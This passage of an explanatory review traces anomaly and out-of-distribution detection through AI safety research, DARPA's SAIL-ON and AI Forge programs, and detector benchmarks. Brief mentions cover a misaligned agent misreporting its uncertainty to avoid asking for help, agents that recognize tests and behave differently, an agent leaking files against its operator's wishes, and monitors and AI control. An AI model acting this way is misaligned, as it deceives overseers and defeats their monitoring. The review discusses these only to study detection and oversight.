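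Yet Plaut sees less value in inventing more general-purpose detectors, because so many researchers have already worked on them. He and his colleagues instead tested existing detectors in settings that matter for safety. One was CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. In training the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so training does not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent may head for the wall anyway.

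Sophisticated OOD detectors were ineffective at recognizing this change. A simple rule did better: the agent should ask for help if it has spent a while on a level without solving it. The detectors probably struggled because the agent had already seen plenty of coins and walls, and only the relation between them was new.

Plaut has also studied what an agent should do when it is unsure. With Stuart Russell and others, he designed an algorithm for an agent that can consult a mentor in a setting where some errors are irreversible. They proved that, over time, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking falls to zero. In another study, Plaut and his colleagues found that language model agents tend to act even when there is danger. They then told the agents in the prompt that they could quit, and should do so if they could not rule out negative consequences. Safety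 rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

Dietterich had seen more room for improvement in responding to anomalies than in detecting them. The instruction to quit improved the agents' responses without adding a detector, but it relies on their cooperation. Plaut grants that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his methods for training agents, not for catching misaligned ones after deployment.

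Arb Research places anomaly detection within heuristic explanations, a mathematical program that is the specialty of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's researchers want to explain a network's behavior mathematically and use the explanation to predict when a novel input will lead to extreme behavior. They currently aim to estimate properties of a network's outputs with a guarantee that the estimates are at least as accurate as those from sampling.

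Random sampling is a poor way to estimate how often a rare event happens. If a model reveals a password on one input in a million, a test of 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no such case, and the estimated rate would then be zero. An explanation of how the network computes its outputs might give a better estimate without waiting for the event. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the explanation would also define what is normal, and the detector would flag an output that the usual explanation does not account for.

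ARC's program is small but active. In *Returning to ARC*, a researcher rejoining the organization writes that it will use mechanistic explanations to detect and address misalignment, and will probably grow quickly. The researcher also thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of work.

### What three AI companies published

Delaney and colleagues counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They found 80 by going through the companies' websites by hand and searching a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to the single approach that fit best, and checked their choices with a language model.

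The largest group by far was the 31 papers (39%) on improving the use of human feedback in training. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers (24%), robustness had 10 (13%) and safety evaluations had 9 (11%). Five smaller approaches made up the other 11. The researchers found no papers on multi-agent safety or on controlling untrusted AI systems.

Interpretability's large share is partly due to Anthropic, which produced most of those papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than the commercial incentives that all three companies share.

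The researchers drew up their categories after consulting experts and reading older agendas, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Under robustness, they describe a fail-safe for unusual situations, in which a chatbot might decline to comment or a car might come to a controlled stop. They add that recognizing such situations is still an unsolved problem. The fail-safe therefore depends on anomaly detection, but the researchers did not treat it as a separate approach.

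If all ten robustness papers had been about anomaly detection, the topic would have made up 13% of the total. The real share was probably much lower, because the robustness category also covers training on deliberately difficult inputs and preventing models from learning misleading patterns. For example, a car that has learned to stop at red octagons may drive past a stop sign of another shape. A few relevant papers may also have gone into other categories, since each paper was counted in only one.

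The count cannot show a decline because it combines 31 months into one total and has no earlier period for comparison. It also leaves out Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, before its merger with DeepMind in April 2023. The search could miss a paper on OOD detection if its title had no safety term and none of the companies' websites linked to it.

Companies also keep some of their research secret. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness, because a published defense can help attackers defeat it. The same reasoning applies to anomaly detectors, since an attacker who knows what a detector flags can try to look normal.

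The researchers also considered whether companies have business reasons to pursue each approach. They found several for robustness, which prevents embarrassing failures, may help satisfy regulators of driverless cars and surgical robots, and lets companies sell AI for high-stakes uses. By contrast, they identified three approaches that might progress slowly without outside support: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and "model organisms" (simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behavior).

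Funders should be careful about using this analysis to assume that companies will pay for anomaly detection anyway. Although anomaly detection falls under robustness, the count does not show that companies were paying for it. Training a model to handle strange inputs makes it more useful, but a detector that makes the model refuse them may make it less useful, so companies with a business reason to fund the training may not have one to fund the detector.

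The zero for AI control is another reason for caution, because a topic can be missing from companies' papers shortly before they take it up. Researchers elsewhere had already published on control in 2023, and by November 2025 Arb Research had listed 22 papers and posts on it and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those involved.

### How many people work on each agenda

Arb Research estimates staffing in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. Its figures for 2025 give a rough idea of anomaly detection's place in safety research.

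| Agenda in Arb Research's review | Estimated staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (interpretability) | 100–200 | 33 |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ | 34 |
| Safeguards, such as classifiers and monitors | 100+ | 6 |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 | 11 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
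| Heuristic explanations, including mechanistic anomaly detection | 1–10 | 5 |

Even comparing the low estimate for reverse engineering with the high estimate for heuristic explanations, reverse engineering has ten times as many people. The gap between heuristic explanations and AI control is less certain because their ranges overlap. Control could have as few as 5 people and heuristic explanations as many as 10. Anomaly detection is only one of two applications that the review names for heuristic explanations, along with estimating low probabilities.

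The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort. At least 100 people work on safeguards, which have 6 listed papers and posts, while at most 50 work on control, which has 22. Control therefore has at least seven times as many listed items per person. Companies may build safeguards for their products without writing them up, and an anomaly detector in a company's monitoring system could also go unrecorded.

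Arb Research lists no safety team at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI with anomaly detection in its name, although teams for safeguards, mitigations or robustness may well use the method. Its list includes interpretability teams at all three companies. Anthropic also has a team for control and another for alignment evaluations, and a group at Google DeepMind works on both.

The staffing estimates are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of the work. They allow the same person to appear under several agendas, so adding up the figures would count some people more than once.

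According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the reviewers collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two online forums. They also followed links from newsletters, social media and conferences, then divided the work into about 70 agendas. This search would normally miss a computer vision paper on OOD detection that used none of the three terms. The reviewers also left out misuse, one of the 2021 agenda's two reasons for studying anomaly detection.

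Comparing the review with earlier editions would not reveal a trend either. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have produced only about 360 links, and they say they also looked harder. They changed the main division from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box". They also caution that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against its relevance.

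### Changes of name

Some work on anomaly detection continues under other headings. David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose wrote a paper on mechanistic anomaly detection in language models, but Arb Research lists it with methods that use existing models to align other models, so a count of only the five items under heuristic explanations would exclude it. Anthropic wants to know whether a model reaches its outputs "for the right reason", which is close to the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection. It lists this question under understanding model cognition.

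Anomaly detection does not require anyone to specify the failure in advance, which helps distinguish it from newer methods that might seem to be the same thing renamed. A lie detector is designed to detect lies, and a concept monitor is designed to detect a concept its designers chose, so their popularity should not be counted as popularity for anomaly detection.

Model diffing, which compares a model before and after additional training, comes closer. One project in Arb Research's list uses the differences to discover rare undesired behaviors. The original model serves as the reference, much as the weaker model does in Anthropic's proposal. The review estimates that 10 to 30 people work on model diffing, more than on heuristic explanations. But the comparison can reveal only what the additional training changed, so it would miss a flaw already in the original model.

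Monitoring a model's written reasoning is harder to classify. A monitor can search the text for particular offenses, but a capable language model used as the monitor can also flag something suspicious that it was not instructed to look for. It then does part of what Dietterich wanted from an anomaly detector, without comparing the case with reference data. Arb Research describes safeguards as a defense against both known and unknown attacks, so they overlap with the older goal too. A filter trained on known attacks may block a new one that resembles them, but it has no general way to recognize that an attack is new.

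New names can therefore explain only part of the change. Since 2023, anomaly detection has lost priority in research on the safety of advanced AI, where most of the people in these estimates work on interpretability, evaluation and safeguards. The same evidence does not show that fewer people study anomaly detection overall, and computer vision researchers have continued to publish on it, as in the insect and wildlife studies of 2025 and 2026. Its earlier priority in safety research was also lower than the 2021 agenda suggests, since *Concrete Problems* mentioned it only as a related field.

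None of these counts measures how useful the research is. A problem may attract many papers because it is easy to publish on, or few because it is hard or because researchers think it is already solved. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure value more directly by asking 53 experts from academia, industry and civil society to rate areas from a list of 105. The experts used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate importance (how likely the research was to significantly reduce harm from AI) and tractability (whether $10 million could produce significant progress).

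Separate ratings help because more money may achieve little even on an important problem. But the list was so long that O'Brien and colleagues encouraged the experts to rate only their areas of expertise. If each expert rated 20 areas, an area would receive about ten ratings on average, many from people who had chosen to work on it. The high marks for anomaly detection in *Unsolved Problems* had a similar weakness, because Hendrycks had helped to develop the detectors he was rating.

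## DARPA's move from open-world novelty to interpretability and control

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA funded research on open-world novelty. In June 2026, it and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack. One agency does not represent the whole field, but its priorities are backed by money, unlike those reported in surveys. The novelty program also produced evidence on whether a system that detects an unfamiliar situation goes on to handle it better, a question the safety agendas had left open.

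### What DARPA asked for in 2019

DARPA's call for proposals for the earlier program, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". An open world is a setting where such situations arise, and it can be as small as a board game. If a chess program assumes that the board has eight columns, a ninth column is a novelty. A chess position that has never occurred before is not a novelty in this sense because it breaks no assumption, although an anomaly detector might well flag it.

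DARPA expected the military to use AI widely, and military operations typically involve novel situations. It argued that earlier kinds of AI had handled such situations badly. Expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, were brittle and expensive to update as the world changed. Developers of self-driving cars retrained their systems on many miles of driving that included surprises, which helps only when a similar surprise happens again. Researchers who tested their systems on novel situations often invented the situations themselves.

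Open-set recognition came closer to what DARPA wanted. The agency accepted that these methods could identify some new classes with reasonable accuracy, but complained that they worked only on well-defined tasks, such as noticing letters among images of digits, or animal species missing from the training set. They did not apply when the environment, task, context or goals changed while a system was running. Dietterich's insect classifier, for example, could reject every beetle and still have no way to handle a new sampling procedure.

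DARPA divided the work among three groups. Some teams would each write software that generated novel situations in one domain, such as a game. Others would build AI systems that identified, characterized and responded to those situations. A government team would check the results independently and run a final test on a military application. The plan covered 42 months, with 18 for the first phase and 12 for each of the other two.

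DARPA's call listed anomaly detection as one of ten possible approaches, with others such as causal modeling and fault diagnosis, and stated no preference among them. DARPA planned to score identification and response separately. It even let applicants propose systems that had to be told when a change had occurred, though it wanted them to need as little such help as possible. So in 2019 DARPA already saw detection as one part of the larger task of continuing to act effectively.

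### Eight types of novelty

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAIL-ON ran. Its coauthors include Ted Senator, who managed the program at DARPA, and Bryan Loyall, who helped build one of its agents. DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, and put a firewall between the two groups so that the designers could not prepare for particular novelties.

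The evaluators used interactive and perceptual domains. In the interactive domains, an agent acted to reach a goal in the games Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly and ViZDoom, or in CartPole, a simulated balancing task. In the perceptual domains, a system recognized images or human activities.

The teams also developed a classification of novelty, which they revised several times. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version, which had "rules" where the final one has "environment". Holder and colleagues illustrate the final eight types with chess. *NovPhy* (Pinto, Gamage and colleagues, 2023), a test suite by one of the evaluation teams, illustrates them with Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

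| Type | Example in chess | Example in Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A pig or block has a new color |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | A fan blows objects to the right |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | A familiar updraft becomes stronger |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left |
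| Interactions | An agent that captures a piece loses one of its own | Round wooden objects repel each other and attract everything else |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Gravity pulls upward |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | The updraft starts pushing objects down |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm begins once the first bird is dead |

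Only some of these changes would show up in a single image. An OOD detector for images might catch the new color, but the stronger updraft, the magnetic wood and the reversed updraft are invisible until something moves. Human players also took slightly longer to notice these three. In chess, a slower opponent doesn't change how the board looks. DARPA's criticism of open-set methods therefore had merit, since a system can recognize every object and still mispredict how they behave.

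By the end of the program, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military one. In the final phase, the evaluators also expected agents to characterize each novelty using a vocabulary the teams had agreed on.

### Measuring detection and reaction

A SAIL-ON trial is a sequence of games or other tasks that starts out normal. The evaluators introduce a novelty at a point unknown to the agent, which must report it as soon as possible and keep performing well. A strong baseline agent that cannot adapt to novelty goes through the same kind of trial for comparison.

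The main detection metric is the share of correctly detected trials (CDT). A trial counts only if the agent reports novelty after it begins and never before. If $FP_t$ is the number of normal tasks that the agent wrongly flags in trial $t$, and $TP_t$ is the number of novel tasks that it correctly flags, then over a set of trials $T$

$$\mathrm{CDT}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}\left[FP_t=0\ \text{and}\ TP_t>0\right]$$

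where the bracket is worth 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The evaluators also recorded the share of trials with a false alarm and the average delay before detection in the correctly detected trials.

Suppose an agent plays four trials. It reports the novelty in the first novel game of one trial and in the third novel game of another. In one of the remaining trials it raises an alarm before the novelty appears, and in the other it never raises one. Its CDT is 2/4, or 0.5, and it has a false alarm in one of the four trials. Its average delay over the two correct detections is two games, counting the game in which it made the report.

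This is a strict standard. An agent with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each normal game has a 67% chance of getting through 40 normal games without a false alarm, so its CDT will be only about 0.67 even if it detects every novelty immediately.

Two other formulas measure how well an agent plays after the change. Let $P_\alpha$ be the performance of the agent and $P_\beta$ that of the baseline, before (pre) or after (post) the novelty. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI) are

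$$\mathrm{NRP}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{PTI}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}+P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

For example, if a baseline wins 80% of its games before the novelty and 30% afterwards, and the agent wins 60% afterwards, the NRP is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The agent therefore performs at three quarters of the baseline's earlier level. The PTI is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67, where 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline.

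PTI can be high even when the agent and the baseline both rarely win. If the agent wins 2% of its games and the baseline wins 1%, the PTI is again 0.67, but the NRP is only 0.025. To distinguish quick recovery from eventual recovery, the evaluators computed both metrics over all games after the novelty and over the first 10% of those games. They also computed PTI over the last 10%.

Neither formula contains a term for detection, so an agent that never detects the change can still score well if its strategy happens not to depend on what changed. Holder and colleagues call such an agent "robust" and report that such cases occurred in the program.

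### Scores of individual agents

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for one team's Monopoly agent, built at Arizona State University and Tufts University. An evaluator with separate DARPA funding ran the agent against three baseline players. Each trial lasted 100 games and included one change partway through, such as a different rent or order of properties. Before the change, the agent won 76% of games, compared with 64% for the next best team's agent.

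At this stage the evaluators sorted novelties into new classes (such as a new kind of property), changed attributes (such as rents) and changed representations (such as the position of properties on the board). They also labeled each novelty easy, medium or hard.

| Novelty | Detected by the agent | Games won by the agent | Detected by the best competitor | Games won by the best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
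| New class, easy | 40% | 71% | 20% | 58% |
| New class, medium | 47% | 65% | 20% | 62% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 80% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 90% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 20% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 3% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 13% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

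The agent correctly detected 32% of the hard representation changes and won 82% of the games. It detected 48% of the hard new classes but won 29% of the games. A competitor won 43% of those games while detecting at most 24% of the novelties. Across the nine rows, the rank correlation between the agent's detection rate and its win rate is about −0.2, so the two are almost unrelated.

One reason may be the agent's design. It looks one move ahead and estimates the value of each resulting position from rents, prices and the odds of the dice. It reads some of these numbers from the current state of the game, so it can account for a new rent without sophisticated detection. The agent would also have lost credit for detecting the change if it had raised an early false alarm, even though the false alarm would not have made it play any worse.

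These averages are weak evidence about cause, though. Some changes hurt the agent more than others, and a few may have made the game easier, since the agent won more often after the medium attribute changes than it had before any change. A better test would compare trials of a single novelty when the agent detected it and when it did not.

Pinto and colleagues came closer to separating detection from reaction, because they told seven of their eleven agents exactly when the novelty began. Three of the seven were versions of one neural network that had learned by trial and error how much each shot was worth. One kept its original strategy, another continued training after the change, and the third had an extra component designed for adapting to open worlds.

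When the novelty was a fan, the version that kept its strategy passed 6% of the later tasks, the one that continued training passed 21%, and the one with the extra component passed 73%. All three had perfect information about when the fan appeared, so the difference came from how they used that information.

Perfect information did not help with some novelties. When the slingshot moved to the right, none of the three versions passed any tasks, and when gravity reversed, they passed at most 1%. The version with the extra component still aimed with a planning tool that assumed the old physics. By contrast, when an object changed color, the version that kept its strategy passed 65%, because the new color hardly affected which shot was best.

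People did much better than the agents. Pinto and colleagues recruited 47 volunteers, none of them experienced players, who correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, usually in the first novel task. The best of the agents that had to detect novelty for themselves did so in about 45% of trials. Their detectors checked only for a change in how often the agent passed, and an agent that fired at random still scored 28%. The volunteers also passed 97% of the later tasks with the moved slingshot and 92% with reversed gravity.

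The results for people also suggest that detection can help. In three of the forty combinations of novelty and task that Pinto and colleagues single out, players who took longer to notice the change tended to adapt worse. Players who understand the game well might be better at both noticing and adapting, so the correlation does not prove that early detection caused the better play. In another combination, where a stronger updraft required only a small correction of aim, players did equally well whether or not they had noticed it.

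### The program's lessons

Holder and colleagues concluded that "reaction performance does not directly depend on accurate novelty detection". Agents could cope with novelty by adapting to it or by being resilient to it from the start. Detection takes time and computing power that an agent could use to play well, so designers have to balance the two. Holder and colleagues do not publish team-by-team scores to support this conclusion, but the Monopoly and Angry Birds results fit it.

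They also found that characterizing a novelty did not significantly improve an agent's ability to adapt to it. This finding does not test the main reason Dietterich and Hendrycks wanted detectors to explain anomalies, which was to help the people who investigate an alarm. SAIL-ON's reaction metrics measured only how well the agent itself played.

The kind of domain also mattered. An agent in a game can experiment and gets feedback whenever it acts, while an image classifier shown an unfamiliar beetle cannot experiment and needs someone to supply a label. Results from Monopoly may therefore be weak evidence about detectors that only observe.

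Hiding the novelties behind a firewall kept the tests fair, and Holder and colleagues consider it essential, but it also made the results hard for peer reviewers to verify. For instance, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not describe the exact changes their agent had faced because the evaluators had not revealed them.

The program also did not find a clear way to predict how difficult a novelty would be. In 2019 DARPA had explicitly aimed for an accepted theory of novelty, with measures that matched the difficulty for AI systems. The Monopoly scores show that this goal was still far off in 2021. The agent won more games after representation changes rated hard than after those rated easy, and it also detected more of the hard new classes. Holder and colleagues say that difficulty depends heavily on the agent as well as on the task.

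All this evidence is about success at a task, whereas a safety alarm may be worth having because it makes a system stop. A player who leaves a Monopoly game when the rules change has an NRP of zero, and DeepMind's lava world also gave no credit for stopping safely. SAIL-ON's military domain did give partial credit. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a scoring system in which an agent that avoids friendly casualties earns 1 point if it destroys the target and half a point if it leaves the target standing. The half point is for understanding the novelty just well enough to justify aborting the mission.

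Even the military score measures detection indirectly, by the outcome. An agent that destroyed the target without noticing anything odd would earn the full point and count as having detected the novelty. SAIL-ON thus gives good reason to doubt that better detection automatically improves performance, but much less reason to doubt that detection can prevent harm when a system can stop safely.

### The same gap in language model agents

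The SAIL-ON agents were mostly specialized systems for games, and a general-purpose language model might adapt more easily. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The study addresses a question very similar to SAIL-ON's, though it was not part of that program.

Singh and colleagues recorded how an agent solved a task and listed the assumptions behind its solution, such as being able to write files to a certain folder. They then broke one assumption, for example by making the folder read-only, and checked that the task was still solvable. The agent received the same instructions as before, with no warning of the change. On 140 such tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

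Models' failure to notice the change does not fully explain the drop. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized that something had changed in 80.6% and 80.0% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Their success rates on the changed tasks were 74.5% and 35.5%, respectively. Weaker models more often retried the approach that had just failed.

The comparison favors GPT-5.5 in some ways. Its success rate on the unchanged tasks was already higher, at 97.0% against 71.9%. Singh and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to create the changes, kept only tasks it could solve at least once, and had it judge which stage each agent had reached.

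When Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the models exactly what had changed, the models recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. Information about a novelty can evidently be very useful, but these agents had more of it than an alarm provides, because they knew from the start what had changed. Diagnosis seems to have mattered more here than characterization did in SAIL-ON, possibly because an agent can act on learning that a folder is read-only, but not on learning only that a novelty belongs to the category "interactions".

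Changing the training also improved the response without adding a detector. After ordinary training, a small model succeeded on 57% of the unchanged tasks but only 11% of the changed ones. When half of its training tasks had altered environments, it did about as well as before on the unchanged tasks and succeeded on 28% of the changed ones.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. One clause calls for a technology program led by DARPA "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA was to run the program with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Department of Commerce that works on AI testing and standards. The clause does not mention novelty or anomaly detection.

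The resulting program is AI Forge. DARPA's guide for interested university teams, *AI Forge*, presents 15 research challenges, five for each of the three topics. The challenges draw on the Action Plan and a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA argues that companies underfund this research because it lacks an immediate commercial payoff. The agency offers the universities access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power.

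DARPA does not list SAIL-ON among its reasons for these priorities, so its account does not show that the earlier program's results led to the later one. A 42-month program starting in October 2019, as planned, would have ended in March 2023. SAIL-ON did finish that year, so its end is not a sign of disappointment.

No AI Forge challenge has novelty or anomaly detection in its title, but parts of the work reappear in most of them.

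| Topic | Challenge, in brief | Closest link to novelty or anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal causes of a model's behavior | None |
| Interpretability | Explain failures that develop over many steps | Monitoring for gradual drift in behavior |
| Interpretability | Automate explanations | None |
| Interpretability | Trace the decisions of AI agents | Finding the origin of "anomalous behavior" |
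| Interpretability | Evaluate AI that does scientific research | None |
| Control | Build models that follow intent and know their limits | Asking for guidance when the context changes |
| Control | Track where the parts of an AI system came from | Comparing the behavior of successive versions |
| Control | Contain agents in secure sandboxes | Statistical auditing of agents' actions |
| Control | Correct agents while they are running | Detecting departures from the operator's intent |
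| Control | Design evaluations that predict real performance | Testing agents with sudden changes in their environment |
| Robustness | Withstand corrupted training data | Testing for the effects of hidden backdoors |
| Robustness | Defend against attackers who adapt | Detecting attempts to probe for weaknesses |
| Robustness | Protect groups of cooperating agents | Detecting agents that an attacker has taken over |
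| Robustness | Secure systems that keep learning in use | Telling harmless distribution shift from an attack |
| Robustness | Create credible robustness benchmarks | None |

The control challenge on knowing one's limits is closest to the older safety agendas. DARPA worries that a capability learned in training may fail catastrophically in a new situation, and it wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and request human guidance when the stakes are high. Dietterich's group wanted much the same. But DARPA now wants this ability built into the model, where it would depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, because it considers external safeguards brittle. It also wants tests that can verify the behavior.

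Statistical detection is most prominent in the challenge on continual learning, where a system updates itself from a stream of new data. An attacker can slip harmful examples into the stream a few at a time. A detector that flags every departure from past data would also flag ordinary changes in the world, which the system needs to learn from. DARPA therefore wants methods that can tell harmful examples from ordinary changes.

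Other challenges assume that a problem has already been detected. In the challenge on tracing agents' decisions, researchers must explain the source of a departure from intended behavior after a monitor has found it. In the challenge on correcting agents, they must use such signals to act immediately, for example by taking away one of the agent's tools.

The standard of comparison has also changed, from reference data to what the operator intended. If an agent leaks a confidential file every night against its operator's wishes, a monitor cannot identify the problem from a record of past behavior alone, because the leak is normal for that agent. The monitor also needs some description of the intended behavior. Unusual behavior can also be what the operator wants, as when an agent finds a quicker legitimate way to do its job.

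DARPA has kept SAIL-ON's testing method more clearly than its focus on novelty. In the challenge on predictive evaluation, DARPA wants evaluators to change an agent's environment suddenly and see how the agent fails, much as the SAIL-ON teams did with novelty generators. The tests are now meant to predict whether an agent is fit for a mission, and evaluators must also account for agents that recognize a test and behave differently during it.

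DARPA also uses "AI control" more broadly than safety researchers usually do, to cover any technique that makes a system reliably do what people intend. Only the challenge on sandboxes explicitly assumes that the agent may be untrustworthy, either because its goals differ from the operator's or because it behaves unpredictably on long tasks.

The change from SAIL-ON to AI Forge was more gradual than those two programs alone suggest, because other government programs overlapped with both. DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program, from the same year as the SAIL-ON call, aimed at systems that could judge how well they would perform under given conditions and tell their users. The control challenge on knowing one's limits is closer to that aim than to SAIL-ON's. In 2023, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call sought systems that researchers could show, with high confidence, to be safe.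 DARPA's more recent CLARA program combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning, which is another way to make a system's behavior easier to check.

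## Benchmark tests of detectors

SAIL-ON's evaluators needed games, agents and hidden rule changes. Most research on detectors has relied on a much simpler test, which needs only a trained classifier and two datasets.

### How a benchmark works

Researchers often train the classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. To test a detector, they mix new photographs of the same ten kinds with images from another dataset, such as pictures of house numbers, and compute the AUROC.

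Hendrycks and Gimpel set this pattern in 2016 when they proposed the softmax score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Earlier work on classifiers had often used proprietary or low-quality data, and reusing public datasets made testing much easier. Some of their results were:

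| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC of the softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise, uniform | 0.99 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| Movie reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| 15 online discussion groups | 5 other groups | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Blogs | 0.61 |

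In the last two rows, the same model labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and only the unfamiliar text differs. The AUROC falls from 0.80 on tweets to 0.61 on blogs, which is not far above guessing. Blogs are closer to newspaper style than tweets are.

Researchers call unfamiliar data "near OOD" if they resemble the training data and "far OOD" if they do not. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this resemblance in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a classifier on 100 bird species and sorted other species by how many features, such as bill shape and breast color, they shared with the known ones. The AUROC was 0.88 on the least similar species and 0.79 on the more similar ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, choosing similar unfamiliar classes lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unfamiliar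 classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006.

Datasets of "unfamiliar" images can also contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) found such objects in widely used datasets, and in more than half of the images in some of them, according to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher.

Balachandran found a different mistake when a detector for scanned documents scored an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly scored them as normal. After Balachandran removed memos from the training and reference data, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one as suspicious, and Balachandran attributes that result to the pair being hard.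 This mistake is therefore probably rare in established benchmarks.

### Results up to 2023

Generative models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. They seem better suited to anomaly detection than classifiers because they learn how likely any input is under the training distribution, and researchers had suggested since at least 1994 that a system could refuse inputs with a low likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39.

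The gap is large, at about 1.07 bits per number, or roughly 3,300 bits per image, since each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in three types of generative model, and when they trained on photographs of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

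An outcome can be both likely and abnormal. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that a run of 100 heads would be very surprising. A detector that flagged only unlikely sequences would miss it. Nalisnick and colleagues traced their result partly to the averages and variances of the two datasets, and advised against using likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs until researchers understood it better.

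Classifiers gave better results, but much of the apparent progress in detection came from improvements in ordinary classification. Across the standard open-set benchmarks, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a model's accuracy on familiar classes and its AUROC on unfamiliar ones. They then trained the classifier used in the old softmax method for longer and on more varied versions of the images. On a benchmark with 20 familiar and 180 unfamiliar classes, this raised the method's AUROC from 0.577 to 0.827. Using the largest logit as the score raised it to 0.830, compared with the 0.793 that the best specialized method had reached. Another specialized method reached 0.825 with similar training.

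However, accuracy only partly explains how well a model detects unfamiliar classes. On ImageNet, across models with very different designs, the correlation between the two was 0.88 for unfamiliar classes similar to the familiar ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran about 40 methods under the same conditions, because researchers had been testing on different datasets and sometimes tuning their detectors on the test data. Four of the methods show how much the results vary:

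| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
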